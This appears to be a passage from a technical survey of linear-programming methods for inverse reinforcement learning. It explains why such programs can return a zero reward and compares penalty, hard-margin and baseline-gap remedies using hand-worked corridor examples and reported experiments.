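Cevher lists a noisy teacher, who sometimes departs from the optimal policy, among the challenges for Ng and Russell's program. The program takes one action per state, so a user whose records show two actions in the same state must decide how to handle them. If the user requires both to be optimal, one slip can produce a zero reward. The table gives results for the corridor when the expert always moves right, except in one state where the records show both moves. The reward bound is 1. The figures for this and the other small examples in this section are hand calculations.

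| State with both moves | Condition on the values | λ₀ | Solution for positive λ below λ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V1 = V2 ≤ V3 | 2 | (0, −1, 1) |
| 2 | V1 = V2 = V3 | 0 | none |
| 3 | V1 ≤ V2 = V3 | 2 | (−1, 1, 1), then (−1, 0, 0) from λ = 1 |

A slip in state 2 is the most harmful. The two moves there lead to opposite ends of the corridor, so V1 must equal V3. The expert's moves in states 1 and 3 require V2 to lie between V1 and V3, so all three values are equal. Keeping only the more frequent move in state 2 would avoid this, but it would require assuming that the other move was a mistake.

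An expert can take different actions in the same state without contradicting itself. Suppose the expert sometimes moves left and sometimes right from state 2, but then stays at whichever end it reaches. The reward (1, 0, 1) fits this behavior, because both ends have value 2 and the middle has value 1.

A perfectly consistent policy, on the other hand, can be impossible to explain. For example, a driver might change lanes at every step. Leaving the slow lane is optimal only if the fast lane is worth at least as much, and leaving the fast lane is optimal only if the reverse is true. Only constant rewards satisfy both conditions. The driver may enjoy changing lanes, but a reward that depends only on the current lane can't express that.

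*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric test for such cases. The test treats each row of the matrices D_a as a point and checks whether the origin lies inside, on the boundary of, or outside the points' convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. If the origin is outside, some reward makes the expert policy strictly optimal. If it is on the boundary, at least one tie is unavoidable. If it is inside, then according to the paper, no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal.

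Taken literally, the last case never occurs, because a nonzero constant reward always satisfies the constraints. The entries of every row add up to zero, so the points lie in a common plane through the origin and their hull has no interior in the full space. The test becomes useful if we check whether the origin is inside the hull within that plane. If it is, only rewards with no margin anywhere satisfy the constraints. For the lane-changing driver, the two rows are opposites, so the origin is halfway between them.

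### A target that moves

An expert can also contradict itself because its goal changes. Zhu and colleagues test this on a 48-by-48 grid with an expert they call the greedy snake. One square has a reward at any time, and when the expert collects it, a new reward appears on a random square. The actions and the 10% chance of a random action are the same as on their 16-by-16 grid. The recorded trajectory contains 2,022 actions and 48 changes of reward location.

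If the expert crosses a square on its way to an eastern target and later on its way to a western one, a single reward has to make both moves optimal. Over a long trajectory, many squares have conflicting requirements like those in the corridor. Zhu and colleagues warn that solving the linear program directly is then likely to give a reward of zero.

Their remedy is to divide the trajectory at the times when the reward moves and learn a separate reward for each segment:

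1. List the squares that the expert visits in the segment.
2. Keep only the rows and columns of the transition matrices that belong to those squares.
3. Impose the optimality constraints on those squares alone.
4. Repair any row that no longer sums to 1. If an action has some destinations inside the segment, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. If it has none, assume that the action leaves the expert where it is, as if it had hit a barrier.
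5. Solve the program with λ = 0.5 and R_max = 100, and take the square with the largest reward as the estimated target.

The estimated target matched the true one in every segment, and the optimal actions under the learned rewards matched 94% of the expert's actions. The average segment took 9 milliseconds to solve, and the whole trajectory took 432 milliseconds. Solving is fast because each problem is small. A segment averages about 42 actions, so it involves a few dozen squares, while the full grid has 2,304.

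A straight route shows why the method can find the target. Leave out the random movement and suppose that the expert walks along N squares, with the target last. Stepping off the route now leaves the expert in place, so the best alternative to moving forward is to stay put. The margin in each square before the target is the value of the next square minus the value of the current one. At the target it is zero, because several actions have the same effect there. The total margin is therefore V_N − V_1, half of what it was in the N-state corridor, and the threshold is half as large too:

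λ₀ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(N−2).

This is at least 1 for any route of two or more squares, so the weight of 0.5 is below the threshold whatever the discount factor. Reward on the target raises the total margin and reward on any other square lowers it, so the solution puts R_max on the target and either zero or −R_max everywhere else.

Random movement makes the reduced model less accurate. On a straight stretch, a sideways step leaves the route 94% of the time, and the remaining 6% is split evenly between moving forward, moving back and staying. If we rescale that row as in step 4, a sideways step moves the expert forward a third of the time instead of 2%. Zhu and colleagues say that incomplete rows usually cause only some approximation error and that they rescale the rows if necessary.

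Zhu and colleagues gave the method the true split times. They say they did this for convenience and that other methods, such as change-point detection, could estimate the times in practice, but they report no results with estimated times. The true times also reveal much of the answer, because the reward moves when the expert reaches it, so the target is the square where each segment ends. A rule that picked that square would find every target without learning a reward. The experiment shows that splitting the data avoids the zero reward, but it is weak evidence that the method can locate an unknown goal.

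The match in actions is harder to get from such a rule, though some of the roughly 120 mismatches may be harmless, because a target to the northeast can usually be reached equally fast by going north or east first. The paper doesn't count such ties separately.

### Rewards built from features

Zhu and colleagues also write that, for an expert like the snake, Ng and Russell's original approach to trajectories would make the program infeasible or leave the all-zero reward as the only feasible one. The program can't be infeasible, because the all-zero reward satisfies every optimality constraint. Fischer writes that Ng and Russell's versions for large state spaces and for recorded trajectories don't impose those constraints.

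In a very large or continuous state space, the program can't have a separate variable for each state's reward. Ng and Russell instead use a weighted sum of features, which are basis functions like Choi and Kim's but depend only on the state:

R(s) = α_1 φ_1(s) + α_2 φ_2(s) + … + α_d φ_d(s), with every α_i between −1 and 1.

The reward is a weighted sum of features. For a car, The Gradient suggests average speed as one feature. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so it is the sum, with the same weights, of the values the policy would have if each feature were the whole reward. The problem therefore stays linear, and only the weights are unknown.

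An infinite state space also has infinitely many optimality constraints, so the method checks only a finite sample of states. And the features may be too crude to express any informative reward that makes the expert optimal. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, explains that the method therefore replaces the constraints with a soft penalty. With x standing for the expert's advantage over another action in a sampled state, the program is:

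```
maximize     sum over sampled states of  min over a ≠ a1 of  p(x)

             where p(x) = x     if x ≥ 0
                   p(x) = 2x    if x < 0

subject to   |α_i| ≤ 1    for every feature i
```

A violated constraint thus counts twice. Choi and Kim kept this factor of 2. It applies only when the reward makes the expert's action look worse than another one, whereas λ penalizes every unit of reward, even when the reward explains the expert perfectly. Fischer's account of this version contains no L1 penalty.

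It can still return zero. Doubling all the coefficients doubles every x and every p(x), so the scaling argument that gave λ₀ also applies here. The solution is zero if every nonzero choice of coefficients gives a negative total, and has at least one coefficient at 1 or −1 if some choice gives a positive total.

For example, suppose the only feature for the lane-changing driver is 1 in the fast lane and 0 in the slow lane. Any nonzero coefficient then gives one of the driver's two choices a positive score and the other a negative score of the same size. The program doubles the negative score, so the total is negative and the program returns a coefficient of zero.

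The factor can also hide a failure. Suppose the corridor has a single feature, which is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, so the reward is (0, α, 0). No nonzero α makes the expert optimal in all three states:

| α | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 | Total with factor 2 | Total with factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −1 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| −1 | −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With a factor of 2, the solution is (0, −1, 0). An agent with this reward would never leave state 1, because leaving would mean passing through state 2. With any factor above 3, the program returns zero, as would the original program, which strictly requires every margin to be at least zero. The zero is more useful here because it shows that the feature is unsuitable. An L1 penalty with λ above 0.5 and the factor left at 2 would also produce a zero, but for the unrelated reason that the margin is then too small for the size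 of the reward.

### Learning from recorded trajectories

The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls it more realistic to assume that the learner sees only a finite set of trajectories. The learner may then not know what the expert would do in most states. Ng and Russell's version for this case compares whole policies from a fixed starting state s0:

1. Estimate the expert's value from s0 for each feature, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories.
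2. Start with one randomly chosen policy and estimate its value in the same way from simulated runs.
3. Choose coefficients between −1 and 1 that maximize the sum of p(expert's value − other policy's value) over all the policies generated so far.
4. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward, add it to the set and return to step 3.

The procedure stops when the reward is satisfactory or, in The Gradient's description, after a large number of rounds. It uses simulation to evaluate the policies it generates. Simulation isn't needed to reconstruct the expert's full policy, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

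In the corridor, let s0 be state 1 and give each state its own feature, so that the coefficients are the rewards. Suppose the first generated policy always moves left. The expert's advantage over it is −R1 + 0.5R2 + 0.5R3, so the first reward is (−1, 1, 1). Under this reward, a policy that alternates between states 2 and 3 does as well as the expert, and a solver may return it in step 4.

The expert's advantage over the alternating policy is (R3 − R2)/6. Adding this to the objective once doesn't change the solution, because an extra unit of R2 still gains 0.5 against the first policy and loses only 1/6 against the second. If the solver keeps returning the alternating policy and we keep adding it, the reward changes to (−1, −1, 1) only when the set contains four copies. The expert policy is then the only optimal one. If a user discarded duplicate policies, the tie would remain.

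Parr calls the original trajectory algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. Cevher presents a version that limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to 1, instead of limiting each coefficient separately. The scaling argument holds under either limit, so both versions return a zero reward if the expert does worse on balance than the comparison policies under every nonzero reward.

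### Finding the cause of a zero reward

When the finite-state program returns a zero reward, the first step is to solve it again with λ = 0 and check the total margin. The reward itself can be misleading because a solver may return a nonzero constant. If the total margin is positive, the original λ was too high. Dividing that margin by the L1 norm of the new reward gives a lower bound on λ₀, and any weight below this bound produces a nonzero reward.

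If the total margin is zero, no penalty weight will help. The remaining causes call for different repairs:

| Cause | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with identical effects | Compare each action's transition probabilities with those of the expert's action, state by state | Remove the duplicates in each state |
| Contradictory data | Solve separately for each expert, time period or task | Learn separate rewards, or discard likely mistakes |
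| Unsuitable features | Give every state its own reward, or add features | Keep the richer set of features |

Duplicate actions are worth checking for first because they are easy to find. If the corridor's action list contains "move right" twice under different names, the best alternative in every state is as good as the expert's action, so all the margins are zero under every reward. λ₀ then falls from 3 to 0, even though nothing is wrong with the demonstrations. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes such duplicates by assumption.

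When the transition probabilities are estimates, sampling error alone can make the total margin slightly positive. The same paper warns that such errors can easily make a problem with unavoidable ties seem to have a strict solution, or leave it with no useful solution. Suppose two actions each lead to the fast lane half of the time from either lane, but the estimates are 51% for the driver's usual action and 49% for the other. The total margin is then 0.04(R_fast − R_slow). With λ = 0, the program returns the largest possible preference for the fast lane, based entirely on sampling error. The threshold is only 0.04, so with a modest penalty weight the program returns zero, which is the right answer here.

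In the feature version, which has no λ, a zero reward can come from the features, the data or the violation factor. Lowering the factor from 2 to 1 often produces a nonzero reward, but that reward may make the expert's action look worse in many states. It is safer to change the features and then count how many sampled states still have a negative margin.

If the linear program still returns a zero reward when every state has its own reward, and the data contain no duplicates or changes of goal, the expert may care about its actions as well as its location, as the lane-changing driver does. Letting the reward depend on the action always removes the zero result for a policy with one action per state, because a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action makes the policy strictly optimal. But that reward only restates the policy, so it doesn't show what to do in states where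 the expert hasn't been observed.

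## Programs that exclude the zero reward without a penalty weight

The all-zero reward satisfies every optimality constraint in Ng and Russell's program, so the user has to keep the penalty weight λ low enough for another reward to score better. Some later programs have no λ and exclude the zero reward by changing the constraints or the objective. The user has to choose something else instead, such as the size of the margins or a poor policy to compare the expert with.

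### Requiring a margin in every state

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the margin and the L1 norm but turns the margin into a constraint:

```
minimize     ‖R‖₁

subject to   D_a(i) R ≥ 1     for every state i and every a ≠ a1
```

The all-zero reward makes every left-hand side 0, so the constraints exclude it. They also exclude constant rewards and any reward that leaves a tie in even one state. The program needs no reward bound, because minimizing the norm keeps the reward finite.

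The paper describes the program as a support vector machine, a method that separates groups of points by as wide a gap as possible. The points are the rows of the matrices D_a, and the program separates them from the origin. The margins are "hard" because every row must have a margin of at least 1. The number 1 only sets the scale, so requiring margins of 10 would multiply the solution by 10, just as raising R_max from 1 to 10 does in Ng and Russell's program.

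We can solve the two earlier examples by hand. In the corridor, the margin in state 1 plus half the margin in state 3 equals R3 − R1. Both margins must be at least 1, so R3 − R1 is at least 1.5, and so is the norm. The reward (−0.5, 0, 1) has a norm of exactly 1.5 and margins of 1, 2 and 1, so it is the solution. The penalized program's solutions need larger norms to reach the same smallest margin:

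| Reward, scaled so that the smallest margin is 1 | Margins in states 1, 2, 3 | L1 norm | Penalty weights that give the same preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 1) | 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0 to 1 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5, 2.5, 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| (−0.5, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 1 | 1.5 | only 2, in a tie with other rewards |

Shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the hard-margin solution is (0, 1/3, 1). It matches neither of the earlier experts' true rewards, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1). The ambiguity remains without λ, because the two experts behave identically and the program returns the same reward for both. That reward now depends on requiring the same margin in every state. With margins of 0.5, 1.5 and 1 instead, the solution would be (0, 0, 1).

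In the four-state example, the margins in states 2 and 3 add up to R1 − R2. The hard-margin program requires each margin to be at least 1, so the norm is at least 2. Its solution is (0.5, −1.5, 0, 0), with margins of 2, 1, 1 and 1, which makes the expert policy the only optimal one. The penalized solution (1, −1, 0, 0) has the same norm and a total margin of 6 instead of 5, but it leaves a tie in state 3 that no value of λ removes.

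Both results follow from the general fact that Ng and Russell's program, just below the collapse threshold, returns the reward with the largest total margin per unit of norm, while the hard-margin program returns the reward with the largest minimum margin per unit of norm.

### A guarantee for estimated transition probabilities

These examples assume exact transition probabilities. The paper's main theorem covers estimates from data, and gives a number of samples after which the expert policy is very likely to be optimal in the true environment too.

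The theorem assumes what the paper calls β-strict separability: some reward with a norm of 1 gives every margin a value of at least β, where β is positive. The largest possible β is 1 divided by the norm of the hard-margin solution, so it is 2/3 in the corridor and 1/2 in the four-state example. Let ε be the largest error in any entry of the matrices D_a. The proof in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then has three steps:

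1. An error of ε per entry changes a margin by at most ε‖R‖₁. The solution R has estimated margins of at least 1, so its true margins are at least 1 − ε‖R‖₁.
2. The reward with true margins of at least β has estimated margins of at least β − ε. Dividing it by β − ε gives a reward that satisfies the program's constraints and has a norm of 1/(β − ε). Since R has the smallest norm of all such rewards, its norm is no larger.
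3. The true margins of R are therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is not negative when ε is at most β/2.

The L1 norm is used here both for sparseness and because a smaller reward is less sensitive to errors in the model. The first step also gives a test that doesn't require knowing β. If the solution's norm is below 1/ε, the expert policy is optimal under the true probabilities. The paper recommends a version that calculates ε from the number of samples.

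Ng and Russell's program has no such protection when its solution has a tie. Suppose that in the four-state example, the other action in state 3 leads to state 1 instead of state 2 2% of the time. More than half of all samples of 30 such moves would include no move to state 1, and the model estimated from them would be the one we solved. Under (1, −1, 0, 0), the true margin in state 3 is then −0.04, so the expert's action is no longer optimal. Under the hard-margin reward (0.5, −1.5, 0, 0), the margin is 0.96.

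The theorem gives the following sufficient number of samples m, for N states and k actions:

```
m  ≥  64/(αβ²)  ×  ( ((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)² )²  ×  log(4Nk/δ)
```

Here d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to from a single state, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The earlier version of the paper used N instead of d, which gives a much larger number for grids, where each move has only a few possible outcomes.

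The remaining symbol, α, is the minimum probability with which the agent must be able to reach each state in one step from the starting state. This condition is strong, and no starting state in the corridor or in a large grid with local moves satisfies it. The paper gives a separate error estimate for users who can start the agent in any state.

The bound also grows quickly with the discount factor γ. With d = 5 and the same β, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by about 70,000.

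### The comparison with Ng and Russell's program

The paper tests both programs on random problems with γ = 0.1, thirty with five states and five actions and thirty with seven of each. In these problems β is about 0.0032, compared with 2/3 in the corridor. Both programs use the same estimated probabilities. A trial succeeds if the learned reward satisfies the optimality constraints under the true probabilities.

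The hard-margin program succeeded in almost 100% of trials once the sample was large enough, while Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often. On the seven-state problems, the hard-margin program also did better than a multiplicative-weights algorithm, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and a method based on Gaussian processes.

The paper reports that success reached 100% shortly after the sufficient number of samples. It gives that number only up to a constant factor, as N²/β² × log(Nk), which is about 8 million for the five-state problems. The theorem's full formula, with δ at 5% and α at its largest possible value of 1/5, gives about 700 million. Success should already be near 100% at that larger number, because the theorem makes it nearly certain from there on. The paper therefore probably compares its results with the smaller number, which would mean that the theorem requires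 far more samples than are needed in practice.

Neither the account of the experiments nor the appendix on their setup gives the λ used for Ng and Russell's program, so we can't tell how much a better choice would have narrowed the gap. The all-zero reward satisfies the optimality constraints under any probabilities, so it counts as a success in this test, and the program could have reached 100% with a λ large enough to make it return zero every time. The failures must therefore have come from nonzero rewards, not from an excessive λ. A likely cause is ties like those in the four-state example.

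### When no reward has the required margins

The hard-margin program has no solution if, in some state, another action has the same effect as the expert's. The gap between the two actions is then 0 under every reward, and the constraint would require 0 ≥ 1. Such duplicates almost never occur in random transition matrices, but they are common in grids. On Ng and Russell's 5-by-5 grid, the expert stays in the upper-right corner by moving into a wall. Moving up and moving right have the same effect there, so the program has no solution for the whole grid until the user removes one of the two actions there.

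Ng and Russell's program handles an isolated duplicate action better. If "move right" appears twice in state 3 of the corridor, the margin there is 0 under every reward, but the margins in states 1 and 2 still contribute to the objective. The collapse threshold falls from 3 to 2, and any λ below 2 still gives an informative reward.

A contradictory expert also leaves the hard-margin program without a solution. If the corridor's expert moves both ways in state 2, V3 must exceed V1 by 1 and V1 must exceed V3 by 1. A solver then reports that the problem is infeasible, which is easier to notice than a reward of zero.

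Sampling error can hide the problem. In the earlier example of two actions with identical effects, suppose the estimated chance of reaching the fast lane is 51% for one and 49% for the other. A margin of 1 then requires R_fast − R_slow to be at least 50, so the program returns a reward with a norm of 50. The error ε is 0.02, so the norm equals 1/ε and fails the test described above. An unexpectedly large norm suggests that the margins may come from noise.

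The usual remedy in support vector machines is a soft margin, which allows shortfalls but penalizes them. The program would then minimize ‖R‖₁ plus a weight C times the sum of the shortfalls. This makes the zero reward feasible again and brings back a weight that the user must choose. In the corridor, the zero reward is optimal whenever C is at most 1/3, the reciprocal of the collapse threshold of Ng and Russell's program.

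### Maximizing the gap over a poor policy

Kim and colleagues work only with recorded trajectories. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The policy's return is the sum of each share multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the reward.

Kim and colleagues use linear constraints that allow only rewards between −1 and 1 under which the expert's return is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible return, with some allowance for sampling error. The zero reward always satisfies these constraints. A smaller tolerance requires the expert to be closer to optimal under the chosen reward, but they warn that one that is too small can leave only trivial or degenerate rewards.

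From this set they choose the reward with the largest gap between the expert's return and that of a deliberately poor policy. This rules out zero and constant rewards whenever a positive gap is possible. They suggest a random policy as the poor one because it is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions have the same expected reward. The user estimates the random policy's return from a few recorded trajectories, as for the expert.

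To compare this rule with the others, we can apply it to the worked examples with exact constraints, rewards that depend only on the state and a bound of 1. In the corridor, the gap over the random policy is half of F(R), so the rule returns (−1, −1, 1), which is Ng and Russell's solution for λ = 0. In the four-state example, the gap summed over the four starting states is

1.6R1 − 1.2R2 − 0.4R3.

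The best compatible rewards are (1, −1, 0, t), where t can be any number between −1 and 1 because the expert and the random policy spend equal time in state 4. These rewards leave the same tie in state 3 as the penalized solution.

The result also depends on which poor policy the user picks, as the earlier comparison with always moving left showed.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 10 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In every state, the true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other. The expert took the better action only 52% of the time, so it earned 0.952 per step on average, while a random policy would earn 0.95. This small gap makes the problems a hard test for a rule based on the difference between the two policies.

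The error in these experiments was the distance between the occupancy measures that are optimal under the learned and the true reward, which ranges from 0 for identical behavior to 2. Across 200 runs for each sample size, the linear program generally had a smaller error than a maximum-likelihood method. A tolerance of 0.001/√n, where n is the number of trajectories, worked better than 0.01/√n. Adding human comparisons between pairs of trajectories reduced the error further, especially when the feedback included how strongly one trajectory was preferred.

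In this experiment, every version of the linear program that learned only from the expert's trajectories used the gap rule. The results therefore support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much of its accuracy comes from the choice of reward within the set.

### Fixing the reward's total

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which excludes the zero reward. Its method uses several imperfect demonstrators, and the user sets how far each one may fall short of the best possible return. The fixed sum gives these limits a definite meaning, because otherwise scaling down the reward would shrink every shortfall.

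It does not exclude constant rewards. The paper's example gives every state-action pair the same reward. For the corridor, this would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) if rewards depended only on the state. Every policy earns the same return under a constant reward, so this reward satisfies the constraints whatever the demonstrators do.

In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) fix a total in the same way for rewards built from features. They look for feature weights under which small changes to the expert's policy would not raise its return. Weights of zero trivially meet this criterion, so the method requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. But if the features include one indicator per state, equal weights produce a constant reward, which also trivially meets the criterion. The constraint is therefore enough only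 when no allowed weights make the reward constant.

Fixing the total would also make an L1 penalty pointless, because the L1 norm of a nonnegative reward is the sum of its entries, so every allowed reward would have the same penalty. Maximizing F(R) in the corridor with the total fixed at 1 gives (0, 0, 1), the penalized solution for λ between 2 and 3. When negative rewards are allowed, limiting the L1 norm to 1 has the same effect, as in the earlier linear program for λ₀. A user who wants the reward from just below the collapse threshold can therefore find it without searching for λ.

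The 2026 paper adds two kinds of constraints to reduce the remaining ambiguity. The first requires any action that no demonstrator takes in a given state to be worse than the best action there by at least a fixed amount. The paper proves that a policy then loses return in proportion to the time it spends on such actions, apart from an allowance for the demonstrators' own shortfall. The second applies when the user knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least some amount. The reward must then reproduce that gap, which a constant reward can't do. These gaps add up, so if A beats B by 0.1 and B beats C by 0.2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3.

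Within the remaining set, the paper maximizes the average return of the demonstrators minus the return of a poor baseline policy, much as Kim and colleagues do. In the four-state example, with rewards that depend only on the state, this gives (2/3, 0, 1/3, 0), which again leaves a tie in state 3. If we also require a margin of 0.2 in every state, the solution becomes (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0) and the tie disappears. Because the total is fixed, the reward can't be scaled up to meet a larger margin. No reward with a total of 1 gives every state a margin above 2/7, so requiring a larger margin leaves no solution.

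### Results with imperfect demonstrators

The paper tests the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another square. In one case, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal. The comparison method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that demonstrators take better actions more often. The error is the amount by which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best return under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

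| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Baseline gap | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Baseline gap | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more informative because no demonstrator comes close to knowing all the portals. The method combines what they know, whereas maximum entropy barely improves with 19 more demonstrators.

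This measure, however, cannot detect a uniform reward. Every policy is optimal under a uniform reward, including the truly optimal one, so the error would be 0. The low errors therefore show that the learned rewards are compatible with optimal behavior, but not that they rule out other behavior. Kim and colleagues' distance between occupancy measures is a better check for this, because the learner's policy is arbitrary under a uniform reward.

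A second experiment fine-tunes a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. The win rate is how often the model scores the correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. It rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, while maximum entropy averaged 0.323.

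A constant reward would have a win rate of 0, because the paper's formula counts ties as losses. The paper gives 0.5, which is the rate random scores would achieve. Unlike the error on the grid, this test penalizes a degenerate reward.

The baseline in this experiment suits the method unusually well. It writes "unknown" for every tool, which is the same mistake the demonstrators make. Subtracting the baseline from the demonstrators therefore cancels most of their errors and leaves the correct calls. Human demonstrators make more varied mistakes, and a pretrained model, which the paper recommends as a baseline for language models, would match those mistakes less closely.

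### What the user chooses in place of λ

The table compares the rules on the four-state example, with exact data and rewards that depend only on the state. The last column applies to experts so contradictory that only constant rewards fit their behavior.

| Rule | Main choice for the user | Solution | Margin in state 3 | Result if only constant rewards fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total margin with L1 penalty | λ | (1, −1, 0, 0) for positive λ below 3 | 0 | zero reward |
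| Hard margins | relative size of the margins | (0.5, −1.5, 0, 0) | 1 | no solution |
| Gap over a random policy | the poor policy | (1, −1, 0, t) | 0 | any constant reward |
| The same gap with a fixed total | the poor policy | (2/3, 0, 1/3, 0) | 0 | uniform reward |
| The same gap with a fixed total and a required margin | the poor policy and the size of the margin | (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0) for a margin of 0.2 | 0.2 | no solution |

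Hard margins suit a user who has one consistent expert, can remove duplicate actions and wants the learned reward to reproduce the expert's policy. Equal margins are a simple default, but they set the same minimum on how much every mistake matters.

The gap rules are better suited to imperfect experts. Choosing a poor policy is often easier than choosing a value of λ, because a random policy usually works and the user can check whether it performs badly.

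However, these programs need other settings when the experts are imperfect. Kim and colleagues use a tolerance, and the 2026 paper uses a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. When those limits are unknown, the paper recommends starting with mild values and lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data, much as one would tune λ. Its version for large problems also replaces the constraints with penalties for violating them, which adds two weights, both set to 1 in the language-model experiment.
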